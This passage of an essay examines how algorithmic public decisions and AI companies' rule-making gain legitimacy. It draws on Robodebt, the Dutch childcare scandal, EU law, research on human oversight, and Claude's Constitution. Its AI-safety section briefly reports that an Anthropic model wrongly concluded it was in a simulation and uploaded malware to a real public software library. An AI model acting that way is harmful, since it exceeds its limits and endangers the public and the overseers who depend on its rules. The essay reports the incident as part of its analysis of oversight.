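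Lazar responds by giving up strict neutrality where it cannot be achieved and looking to the values behind it, which he takes to be liberty, equality and collective self-determination. He also thinks that someone who settles moral disputes for others on her own initiative fails to respect their equal standing. That objection would apply to inspectors who chose a standard themselves, even if they chose well.

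### Minimums, several standards or a vote

Inspectors could avoid the dispute by testing only for faults that everyone recognises. They could check that the benefits model does not confuse claimants, that it adds incomes correctly, and that it treats identical claims alike. Lazar's account partly supports this approach, since people are more likely to agree on boundaries that exclude the worst conduct than on how to rank everything else.

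Agreed minimums are more useful for showing that a system is unacceptable than for showing that it is acceptable. No reasonable person would defend a model that fails one, which is a strong ground for switching it off. But suppose everyone agreed that at least 75% of flags must be right and that a tool must not flag more than 25% of harmless people in any group. The tool in the example would pass for both groups, even though harmless people in group A would be four times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group. If inspectors tightened the minimums enough to rule out that disparity, people would no longer agree on them.

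Another possibility is to publish results under several standards and let readers judge. This takes little extra work, because all the figures can be calculated from the same counts of right and wrong flags, as ProPublica's critics did with its table. It also makes it harder for a supplier to advertise only the measure on which it does best. An agency should publish these figures whatever else it does.

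But a judge cannot release a defendant under one standard and detain him under another. However many figures the agency publishes, somebody has to set the cut-off and decide whether a bad result on one of them is a reason to stop using the system. If the agency keeps that choice for itself, people can learn from the published figures which standard it preferred, but they have no part in choosing it.

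Voters could choose the standard through their representatives. Stone and Mittelstadt favour democratic authorisation partly because it still works when people cannot agree, since the losers of a vote had as much influence over the result as the winners. Parliament could debate the standard in non-technical terms, such as whether harmless people in every group should face the same risk of jail, or how many wrongful detentions it would accept to prevent one more crime, and leave statisticians to work out the cut-off.

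This is the best of the three replies, and it works best alongside the other two. Agreed minimums would limit what parliament could choose, and published figures would show voters what they had chosen. This reply also changes the purpose of inspection. The standard binds people because parliament set it, and inspectors who report that a tool meets it provide evidence that officials are keeping to it.

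### What a vote leaves to the minority

Suppose group A makes up a tenth of the electorate and the majority votes for predictive parity. A harmless member of group B has a 5% risk of being wrongly flagged under the rule she voted for, while a harmless member of group A has a 20% risk. The majority has respectable reasons for choosing this standard, but its burden falls more heavily on group A. As with the town's smaller language group, having an equal vote does not remove group A's complaint.

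Group A may gain as well as lose from the tool. If it missed 400 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 100, some of the extra victims would be their neighbours. People in group A who fear crime may want a strict tool, and those who fear the police may want a lenient one, so nobody can assume that a single spokesman represents them.

A constitutional right to equal treatment is the usual protection for people whom the majority can outvote, and it would stop a parliament from setting a harsher cut-off for group A out of dislike. It helps less in the harder case, because predictive parity and equal false positive rates are both interpretations of equal treatment. A court enforcing the right would have to choose between them, and its judges would then be voting on a question that parliament had already decided by vote. Public reason has the same limitation, because it requires the majority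 to offer group A a reason that group A could accept, and the majority already has such a reason.

The majority can, however, reduce the harm done by a wrong flag. It could forbid judges to lengthen a sentence because of a score, or use flags mainly to offer treatment or supervision. It could pay compensation to people who were held before trial because of a flag and then acquitted. Harmless people in group A would still get four times as many flags as those in group B, but someone who voted against the rule would find a weekly appointment with a probation officer much easier to accept than two more years in prison.

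## Wrong decisions and the power to contest them

The agency will sometimes fail to meet whatever standard parliament chooses. Suppose the act plainly entitles the claimant to her benefit, but the agency refuses her because nobody read a doctor's letter. The agency can answer that parliament gave it the job of deciding, so she has to accept the refusal until someone with the power to change it does. An operator whose only claim to authority is its model's accuracy has a weaker answer, because this decision was inaccurate.

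This is a good reason to base authority on authorisation, but authorised mistakes do not always bind people, and a claim to authority based on accuracy can hold despite many errors.

### Being bound by a mistake

An authority that bound people only when it was right would settle few disputes, because most people who lose one think the decision was wrong. A man who is sure that a judge misread his contract can go on thinking so, but he must still pay the other side unless a higher court reverses the judgment.

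The duty covers only mistakes that fall within the decision-maker's job. Parliament asked the agency to weigh medical evidence and must have expected some mistakes in doing so. But a claimant could ignore a letter dissolving her marriage, because Parliament never gave the agency that job. German administrative law draws a similar line. An official decision normally stays in force until an authority or a court sets it aside, but it is void from the start if it contains an especially serious and obvious error. Few errors are that obvious, and someone who ignores a demand for payment because she thinks it unlawful will still owe the money if a court disagrees.

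What officials know also matters. Some honest mistakes have to be accepted from any decision-maker. But officials who know that a rule produces wrong decisions and keep applying it cannot excuse the later errors as honest mistakes, even if the proper office issues every decision.

A claim to legitimacy based on accuracy does not weaken with every error. If inspectors have shown that about 5% of a model's refusals are wrong, finding 50 mistakes among 1,000 refusals is no reason to trust it less, though finding 100 would be. But the claim can weaken in an individual case. Suppose the claimant discovers that her file does not contain her doctor's letter, and that such gaps are 50 times as common among people the model wrongly refuses as among those it rightly refuses. Before she looked, the odds that her refusal was wrong were 5 to 95. They are now 250 to 95, a probability of about 72%. The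 model's record gave her a good reason to accept the refusal, but the evidence now suggests that it was probably wrong.

The agency keeps its mandate even after she discovers the mistake, so she must go without the money until somebody corrects the decision. That is a lot to ask of someone who is probably right, and it is hardly fair unless she has a quick way to show the mistake. Lazar counts the power to challenge a decision as part of legitimacy itself.

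### One system or many officials

Suppose a person can apply to five agencies, each of which wrongly refuses 5% of eligible people. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse her is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If all five instead adopt the same model, with a wrongful refusal rate of only 2%, they will all refuse the same 2 in every 100 eligible people.

The shared model makes fewer mistakes. If a million eligible people each apply to all five agencies, the separate agencies will wrongly refuse 250,000 applications and the shared model 100,000. But the shared model will refuse 20,000 people everywhere, whereas the separate agencies will probably refuse nobody everywhere, or at most a person or two.

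Real agencies are never fully independent, because they read the same documents and hire similar staff. Suppose each agency refuses 5% of people overall, but refuses half the time when a file is unusual, as 1% of files are. About 3 people in 10,000 would then be refused by all five agencies. That is a thousand times as many as under full independence, but the shared model still shuts out more than 60 times as many people as these five agencies would.

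Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who write mainly about hiring and lending, argue that the moral problem with decision-making algorithms is the scale of the exclusion. In their view, a job applicant has no general right to an employer who pursues his own interests efficiently. The common complaint that an algorithm is arbitrary, for instance because it has learned to reject graduates of one college for no good reason, is therefore not enough on its own. An applicant whom one firm foolishly rejects can try another, but if every firm uses the same tool, she loses a large part of her opportunities, and that needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, and a rule that merely helps firms make money may not have a strong enough one.

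They add that the same people may lose out even if the tool meets the usual standards of fairness between groups, and even if firms buy different tools, because suppliers often train on the same data. They propose making the decisions less uniform, partly by adding some randomness.

Their first point does not easily apply to the benefits agency. The act defines who qualifies, so a claimant has grounds to complain about a single wrong refusal, whatever happens elsewhere. Randomness would also be a poor remedy, since she is entitled to the money, not just a chance of it. Uniform error is still a danger, because there is often only one agency and her second chance is an appeal. If the appeal office consults the same model, it will tend to repeat the original mistake.

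### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme needed no machine learning to apply one mistaken rule to hundreds of thousands of people. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the Department of Human Services divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income she had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, she had to show that she had not under-reported. If she failed, the department demanded money back.

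For example, a woman might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the other half. The averaging rule would have spread her annual income of A$26,000 evenly, assigning A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. To clear herself, she would have needed evidence of when she had worked, possibly from years earlier, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year.

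Sources disagree about how many people Australia's Robodebt scheme affected. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, while The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the number affected at more than 440,000. Part of the difference may be people who received a demand but did not pay. Some of those affected went without food. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*, the government inquiry found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

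In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised one department that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. A Royal Commission later found that the proposal put to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacles to it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing that proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

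Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in March 2017 that the averaging was unlawful. He did so four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times, but hearings at his level were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling and over four years after the scheme began. Its own Solicitor-General had advised two months earlier that aspects of the method were unlawful.

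Compensation has taken longer still. In June 2026 a federal judge approved A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, as SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports. That averages A$3,800 each and adds to an earlier A$112 million. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says the payments are due before the end of 2026. The total cost to the government is about A$2.4 billion, most of it from cancelling or refunding A$1.76 billion in debts that people had never owed.

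### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance in advance towards childcare, and parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. For years the authority reclaimed the whole allowance from parents who could not prove they had paid their full share. A family that received €10,000 and should have paid €2,000 of its own, but could document only €1,500, might have to repay the full €10,000 because of the €500 gap. Officials also treated groups of families as suspected fraudsters because they used a particular childminding agency.

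A learning algorithm helped choose which applications officials would check. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality in this risk model, and called the practice discriminatory. The model made some people more likely to be checked, and the repayment rule imposed a ruinous debt for any problem the check found.

In 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman criticised the treatment of about 230 families and recommended compensation. Affected parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few persistent members of parliament did most to expose the wider affair. The highest Dutch administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also the parliament that had passed such a rigid law and the judges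 who had applied it.

The government resigned in January 2021. It offered each recognised victim at least €30,000, with more for those who could show greater losses. By 2025 it had recognised roughly 40,000 parents, which implies payments of at least €1.2 billion. Many were still waiting for a final settlement. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that something similar could happen again.

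### What voters and inspectors missed

Both scandals happened under elected governments. Australians voted in 2016 and 2019, while Robodebt was running, and re-elected the same parties both times. Ministers had approved the method without seeing it described, so voters could hardly have judged it. Even 440,000 people made up less than 3% of the electorate, and each voter has only one ballot for everything a government does.

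The Dutch case is more troubling, because by 2021 the facts were public. Two months after the cabinet resigned, the prime minister's party again won the most seats. Its voters may have deplored the scandal but cared more about the pandemic. Voting that way is reasonable, but it makes elections a poor way to correct a wrong done to a small group.

Elections still had some effect. The party that took office in 2022 had made an inquiry into Robodebt "a key election commitment", according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. His government had an interest in exposing its predecessor, which is one of the useful effects of having an opposition. But the averaging had already stopped by then, under pressure from a court case and the previous government's own lawyers.

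Inspectors would probably have caught Robodebt early if they had checked its outputs against the right standard. Recalculating 200 of the debt demands using people's payslips should have exposed the pattern of errors within weeks. But inspectors who checked the demands against the averaging rule would have found the arithmetic perfect. The Ombudsman, an outsider with a duty to investigate, approved the scheme after officials misled him about the legal advice.

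Inspection would have done less for Dutch parents. Until 2019 the courts held that the all-or-nothing repayment demands were lawful, so an inspector applying the law would have recorded a demand for €10,000 over a €500 gap as correct. If she had counted, she might have noticed how often the risk model selected foreigners. But it was not her job to question the law itself, which she would have had to do to see what was wrong with the repayment rule.

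### The kindly master

Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, offers a theory of why people need the power to challenge decisions, beyond its use in catching errors. He starts with a slave whose master happens to be kind. The master never beats him or stops him from doing as he likes. The slave is still unfree, because he acts only with the master's permission, which the master could withdraw tomorrow.

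Pettit concludes that freedom is non-domination. In Rost's summary, people are free when nobody has the capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, and even an unused capacity makes them unfree. The state interferes with everyone, through taxes and prisons, so it avoids dominating people only if they share control over it equally. A benevolent ruler who made no mistakes would fail this test if her subjects could do nothing about her decisions. An operator whose benefits model made no mistakes would also fail it if the operator never responded to claimants.

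One objection is that some capacity to interfere always remains, since no constitution can rule out enough of your neighbours banding together to rob you. If that capacity alone is domination, everyone is always dominated. But if only likely interference counts, a reliably kind ruler does not dominate anyone. Pettit's defenders have answered that, unlike a master, a mob that has yet to organise is not an agent with power over you. This answer seems right but incomplete, and it makes freedom a matter of degree.

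The theory is most persuasive about how people live under such power. A slave has to watch the master's moods, and a claimant can similarly learn to arrange her life around a model, though she cannot flatter it. After Robodebt, somebody on benefits might sensibly have turned down a few weeks of irregular work for fear of a demand for repayment years later, even if no demand ever came.

Pettit also proposes a practical check he calls the tough-luck test. When a decision goes against someone, she should be able to regard it as bad luck under a system she helps to control, and not as someone else's will imposed on her. A refused claimant can see it that way if she has been given the reasons, put her side to somebody independent and lost, but she has less reason to if she never had a chance to reply.

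A right to complain achieves little on its own. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) draw on Pettit and others to identify three conditions people need to contest power collectively: they must be able to organise, power must be divided among separate bodies, and they must have information that the powerful do not control. Cohen and Suzor write mainly about companies, but Robodebt failed on all three. People who had won appeals could not easily find one another because their cases were private. The Ombudsman was formally separate from the department but depended on it for documents. The legal advice that would have won the argument in 2015 stayed in government files.

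To address these failures, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance decisions that raise important points of law, and that officials have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman. It also recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

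### How much process a decision needs

Appeals cost money and take time, so an agency needs a way to decide how much to offer. American courts use a test from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits on the basis of medical reports and a questionnaire, and he argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first.

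The court weighed three things: the importance of what Eldridge stood to lose; the risk that the existing procedure would wrongly take it away, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk; and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. It ruled against him. Unlike welfare, disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and the judges thought doctors' reports were reliable enough for decisions to be made on paper. Eldridge could have a full hearing later and would get back payments if he won. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure and had their furniture repossessed.

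Suppose the benefits agency refuses 20,000 claims a year, 1,000 of them wrongly. It could have an officer phone each claimant before refusing her, at £20 a call. The calls would cost £400,000 a year. If they exposed 60% of the mistakes, they would prevent 600 wrong refusals, at about £667 each. If a wrong refusal costs someone £3,000 in income before she wins on appeal, and she is already behind on her rent, the calls look well worth making.

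The agency could also target the calls. Suppose 2,000 of the refusals go to people with irregular work histories, and 400 of those are wrong. Calling only this group would cost £40,000 and prevent 240 mistakes, at about £167 each. Preventing mistakes among the remaining 18,000 would cost £1,000 each. The test would justify calling the people for whom the model is least accurate first, and very likely calling the rest afterwards.

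This approach usefully makes an agency find out how often it is wrong. But the law professor Jerry Mashaw objected soon after the judgment that the court had reduced due process to a calculation about accuracy and cost, and neglected dignity and equality. A claimant may want to be heard even if it would not change the decision. The figures are also easy to manipulate. An agency that underestimates its error rate will conclude that it needs few safeguards, and will then discover few of the errors that would show its estimate was too low. American law is also less settled on whether first-time applicants have the constitutional protection that Eldridge had as an existing recipient.

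### Rights to an explanation and an appeal

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

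In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice narrowed the loophole left by the word "solely". Until then, it seemed that an agency could avoid the rule by having a caseworker sign each letter. In the case, a bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, an eligibility score produced by a contractor could be an automated decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it.

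In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court ruled that she was entitled to know, in concise and intelligible form, which procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Giving her a formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

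Both rulings would help the refused claimant, who could learn that one more medical report would have changed her score. They would have helped Robodebt's victims even more, because anyone told that the department had divided her yearly income by 26 could have seen the mistake at once.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the part an AI system played in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including eligibility for essential public benefits, and it applies even where a human makes the final decision. It doesn't include a right to have the decision changed, so anyone seeking that must look elsewhere in the law.

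Article 86's start date is slightly unclear. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force a few days earlier, postponed the duties for these high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. A claimant might argue that her right already exists because Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties. An agency could reply that nothing counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Claimants can safely rely on the article only from 2 December 2027.

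### Human oversight

Many of these laws assume that a person who reviews a machine's decisions will catch its mistakes. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, challenged this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found that most relied on abilities that people do not reliably have. In his earlier experiments with Yiling Chen, people who used a risk score to make predictions were poor at judging the accuracy of both the score and their own predictions. More fundamentally, Green worries that oversight makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts blame from the people who chose it to the clerk who signs off on its decisions.

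Even a fairly careful reviewer can introduce more errors than she corrects. Suppose the model refuses 1,000 people and is wrong about 50. A caseworker notices half of those mistakes, but also overturns 5% of the 950 correct refusals. She fixes 25 errors and introduces about 48. Parliament might accept that trade, since paying someone who does not qualify usually does less harm than refusing someone who does, but the decisions would be less accurate overall.

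Later research mostly supports Green, with some important exceptions. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where they were worse. In a 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals in Italy and Germany were about as likely to follow a discriminatory system's recommendations as a fair one's.

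The best contrary evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where faulty software showed staff some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation based on a wrong score, although nobody had told them about the fault. These staff were experienced and had other information about each family, so the finding may not apply to a caseworker who has two minutes per file and sees only the score.

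Green would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it, and would have the public or its representatives review the evidence. The agency could test its caseworkers with planted mistakes, just as it could test its inspectors.

An appeal is more likely than routine review to reveal a mistake, because the claimant knows her own case and has every reason to look for one. But many people never appeal. Some are too ill to argue, and others assume that the computer must be right. If 1,000 people are wrongly refused payments each year, 200 of them appeal and 150 win, the other 850 still go without their money. So a small number of appeals is weak evidence that the decisions are good.

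Here a shared system has one advantage over a hundred caseworkers. If a tribunal finds that the model ignored a letter because of how it was scanned, the agency can search its files for letters scanned the same way and correct every similar refusal, whether or not the person appealed. In 2017, after Carney's five rulings, the department could have used its own records to find everyone assessed by averaging alone, since they all had the same complaint.

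## AI companies that set rules without election

AI companies are the clearest current example of power that relies on inspection instead of election for legitimacy. If the refused claimant asks a chatbot to help with her appeal, its developer's rules partly determine whether it drafts the letter, tells her to find a lawyer or declines to discuss her painkillers. She never voted for the developer, and no tribunal will hear her complaint that the rules are unwise. AI companies mostly answer people in her position by publishing their rules, testing their models and letting some outsiders check the results.

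### What a company's rules decide

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. A few rules are absolute, such as the ban on helping with weapons capable of mass casualties, which no customer can lift. Many others are defaults that a business building a service on Claude can switch on or off within Anthropic's limits. The business's users can then adjust a smaller set. A patient who uses a clinic's Claude-based chatbot is therefore subject to both Anthropic's rules and the clinic's, without having written either.

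Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message, because its answers are "more like policies than individual choices". If the message asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most senders are probably curious or trying to stay safe, so Claude should answer. But Anthropic thinks some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. That may well be the right rule, but it means refusing 999,999 harmless people to stop one, which is the sort of choice a legislature makes when it bans a chemical.

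AI companies also change their rules. Yeniçağ's *Anthropic'ten radikal adım*, a Turkish newspaper report, describes a revision of Anthropic's usage policy that banned fake accounts in political campaigns, tracking people without their consent, and developing control software for weapons. The revision also relaxed a general restriction on targeting voters with personalised messages. Most people would welcome the bans, but political parties disagree about how far campaigns may target voters, and here a company settled part of that question. Companies enforce their rules too, for instance by suspending accounts. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* compares the companies' work to that of all three branches of government.

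### Whether customers are governed

A defender of the companies can reply that refusing to sell something is not governing. An author whose printer turns down her pamphlet can go to another printer, and AI companies differ enough that a customer who dislikes one company's philosophy can likewise buy from another. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Microsoft published a code of conduct for AI on 14 September 2026. The code rejects the idea of AI welfare or legal personhood, whereas Anthropic calls itself deeply uncertain about Claude's moral status.

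Users' consent can justify many of the rules that companies set for chatbots. A novelist whose chatbot won't write a torture scene can try a different one or write the scene herself, so her agreement to the terms of service is probably all the justification the company needs. Consent is a less convincing justification when all the leading developers have the same rule, or when the person affected is not a customer. When a caseworker uses a model to summarise a claimant's letters, the claimant did not choose the supplier and cannot switch to another.

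Customers also differ greatly in how much pressure they can put on a developer by threatening to leave. If one business pays £1 million a year and 10,000 individuals pay £50 each, the business can threaten to withdraw twice as much revenue as all the individuals combined, even though the individuals would have 10,000 votes in an election.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, law professor Gilad Abiri suggests requiring publicly made rules for systems that have a real effect on what people can say and who sees it, what opportunities they have, or what courts and officials decide. For other systems, publishing the rules and registering the system might be enough. This threshold seems sensible, but a general-purpose model can be both above and below it, since the same model may write a torture scene and summarise a claimant's letters. The threshold would therefore work better if it applied to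 uses rather than whole models.

### Abiri's argument from social media

Abiri argues mainly from the history of social media companies. When people questioned their power over speech, the companies began to imitate courts by writing their rules in legal language, hiring professional decision-makers and offering appeals. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that gives reasons for its decisions and aims to set precedents. Abiri thinks procedures like these make decisions less arbitrary and so can legitimate how a company applies its rules, but not its position as the rule-maker.

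Suppose Facebook deletes a woman's post and the Oversight Board restores it after a careful and impartial review. She has had a fair hearing, but nobody she elected helped make the rule the board applied. If the rule had clearly banned her post, an equally fair hearing would have gone against her. Abiri thinks the same is true of AI companies that write constitutions for their models.

Abiri argues that the largest platforms and AI developers perform public functions, so people judge them by public standards. He is answering the objection that private bodies make rules all the time without anyone expecting an election, as when a newspaper editor decides which letters to print. Companies perform public functions to different degrees, so his threshold is important to the argument.

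Abiri is writing about perceived legitimacy, so his argument is a prediction about what people will accept, and his own evidence for it is mixed. He cites research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people more accepting even of online censorship. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. A company might use legal form to win acceptance for its own rules, though Abiri expects such acceptance to be fragile in democracies. His distinction is stronger as a moral claim, because even if everyone accepted a company's rules, they would not have given it the authority to make them.

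### Integration, familiarity and contestation

Integration, one of three principles Abiri offers for fixing the problem, means making the rules through institutions whose authority a community already accepts. Statutes or formal regulations would govern a public agency's use of AI, and an industry code supervised by a regulator could govern a private company's. The body that adopts the rules should publish its reasons, revise the rules on a schedule, and answer people who petition for a change.

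Familiarity means that ordinary people can find the rules, understand them and predict roughly how they will apply. A company would publish a short rulebook in plain language, keep its terms stable, announce important changes in advance and explain them. It would use whatever form local people are used to trusting, which might be a court's reasoned judgment in one country and an expert commission in another.

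Contestation lets people get a review of decisions that seriously affect them. They need an easy way to complain, an impartial reviewer, a published deadline and a remedy. Abiri adds that the company should not choose which cases the reviewer hears or which records the reviewer sees, and that its failure to reply should not count as a refusal.

A company could do most of what familiarity and contestation require by itself, but integration needs a public body, and someone has to decide which public that body represents. Claude has users in dozens of countries, and Abiri suggests that national or even city bodies could write a basic set of rules for other places to add to. A user in Kenya would still live mostly under rules that foreigners wrote, though her own parliament could change some of them. Some governments would also use their power over a model's rules to silence critics, so a company's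 freedom to refuse them has some value, even though nobody elected the company.

### How the companies describe their own authority

Anthropic's constitution for its AI model, Claude, includes a test for illegitimate power. Claude should ask whether someone is gaining or using power by methods widely seen as fair, whether elections, courts, a free press or other oversight can check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

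Anthropic's power does fairly well on the legitimacy test in its constitution. The constitution lists "building better products" as a fair way to gain power, courts and journalists can scrutinise the company, and the constitution itself is public. But selling a better product shows only that the company gained its power fairly. It does not give the company a right to make rules for people who never bought the product, just as a friend who invests well has no right to run your finances.

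Anthropic uses the word "legitimate" in a narrower sense when it describes itself. Where the company, its business customers and users disagree about safety, Anthropic's own "legitimate decision-making processes get the final say". This excludes anyone who steals the model and employees who bypass the official process. The rule is a sensible protection and resembles a delegation chain, except that it ends with the company's leadership instead of voters. Anthropic does accept that government regulation can legitimately influence its decisions.

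Anthropic says that Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, and several Claude models commented on drafts. It also thanks 17 outside commenters by name, including a Catholic bishop, a priest and several AI researchers. In W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, Askell said she hopes to consult as widely as possible, first with the main religious and political groups in the United States and then in other countries. She mentioned a criticism that Claude avoids religion when people talk about grief. Such advice probably improves the rules, but Anthropic chooses the advisers and can ignore them.

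According to the Harvard Gazette, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain told an audience that Anthropic has been open that Claude's constitution is not one "flowing from the governed". Anthropic says it chose the word "constitution" partly for its other sense, what a person is made of. A critic in Lawfare objects that the word still borrows the symbolic authority of public law for a corporate product. Another Lawfare article is more favourable because the published text seems to invite public review, while other companies keep their models' standing instructions private. Both seem right, since publication lets people criticise the rules but gives them no vote on amendments. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi agrees that the text must stay easy to amend for now and asks how amendments should be made.

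OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, first published in 2024. It similarly ranks OpenAI's basic rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. OpenAI also says that humanity should control how people use AI and shape its behaviour. Humanity has no procedure for exercising that control over the Model Spec, so for now OpenAI decides what the document requires.

### An elected government and an unelected company

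A dispute in early 2026 complicates the idea that elected bodies should always decide. Abiri (2026) recounts in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government then named the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. The US military still used Claude in its March strikes on Iran, according to several news reports he cites.

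Abiri points out that the constitution had no part in this, because Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models. The company told *Time* that models for the military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". He takes this as an admission that the constitution does not govern them, though the company said only that they might not be trained on it. His complaint about secrecy still holds, because outsiders cannot tell which rules those models follow.

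If election gives authority, the government seems to have had a better claim to it than Anthropic. Anthropic could answer that it was not trying to govern anybody, just as a printer can refuse to print a government leaflet without claiming a right to run the country. The government can go to another printer. That answer becomes weaker as a supplier becomes harder to replace, and by Abiri's account the military had built Claude too deeply into its classified systems to remove it quickly. Abiri concludes that legislatures and treaties should decide whether AI may identify bombing targets. That conclusion is compatible with both sides' positions, because a department's demand for "all lawful purposes" leaves open what Congress should make unlawful.

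### Asking the public

Companies have sometimes asked the public for rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the country by age, sex, income and region, to propose and judge principles for a model. The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and compared it with another trained on Anthropic's own. According to Abiri, the two sets of principles overlapped by roughly half, and the public's set emphasized impartiality and accessibility more. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and scored as well as the other on tests of language and reasoning.

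He is frustrated that the 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment and, he says, uses none of its lessons. The second claim is doubtful, because Anthropic now asks Claude to be even-handed and fair to people across the political spectrum, which is close to what the public emphasised. Outsiders cannot tell whether the experiment influenced that request.

Abiri's use of the bias results is also a little odd. Less bias is a reason to prefer the public's principles if the goal is good outputs. But he thinks the public has a right to make the rules, and it would have the same right if the model trained on its principles had been slightly more biased. The experiment is better evidence that public participation is practical than that the public has authority.

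In a later exercise, reported in August 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in different countries about how its models should behave, compared their answers with the Model Spec, and revised some passages. The immediate change was to the document, whereas Anthropic's experiment produced a new model.

A sample of 1,000 people can estimate public opinion fairly well, but its members cannot authorise anything unless somebody with authority gives them that power, as a legislature might do for a citizens' assembly. In both exercises the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. If 70% of participants had voted to forbid a profitable use of the model, nothing would have obliged the company to stop selling the model for that use.

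### Who inspects the companies

Inspectors could use a published constitution as a standard, but publishing one is not an inspection. Anthropic promises to report where Claude's behaviour departs from its constitution, and has done so, which is useful, but the company is still reporting on itself. Harvard Gazette describes a case in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 wrongly persuaded itself that it was working on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library, arguably breaking one of the constitution's absolute rules. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's think tank, conceded that Claude does not always follow the constitution.

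Abiri argues that voluntary promises have a poor record of surviving commercial pressure. His example is OpenAI, which announced personalised advertising in January 2026 after, he says, two years of insisting that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI. But his footnote quotes a milder statement, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising "a last resort". That wording left open the possibility of advertising later, as would a promise the company could withdraw.

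In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having third-party evaluators work inside it. Altman pledged that month that OpenAI would match this. Embedded evaluators could see how a model behaves during training and talk to the staff who built it, so they might have much better evidence than outsiders who get a finished model for a week. They are also easier to influence. If the company can choose, pay and dismiss them, they depend on it for both access and income. Their work counts as demonstrated inspection only if they may publish a bad result without the company's permission.

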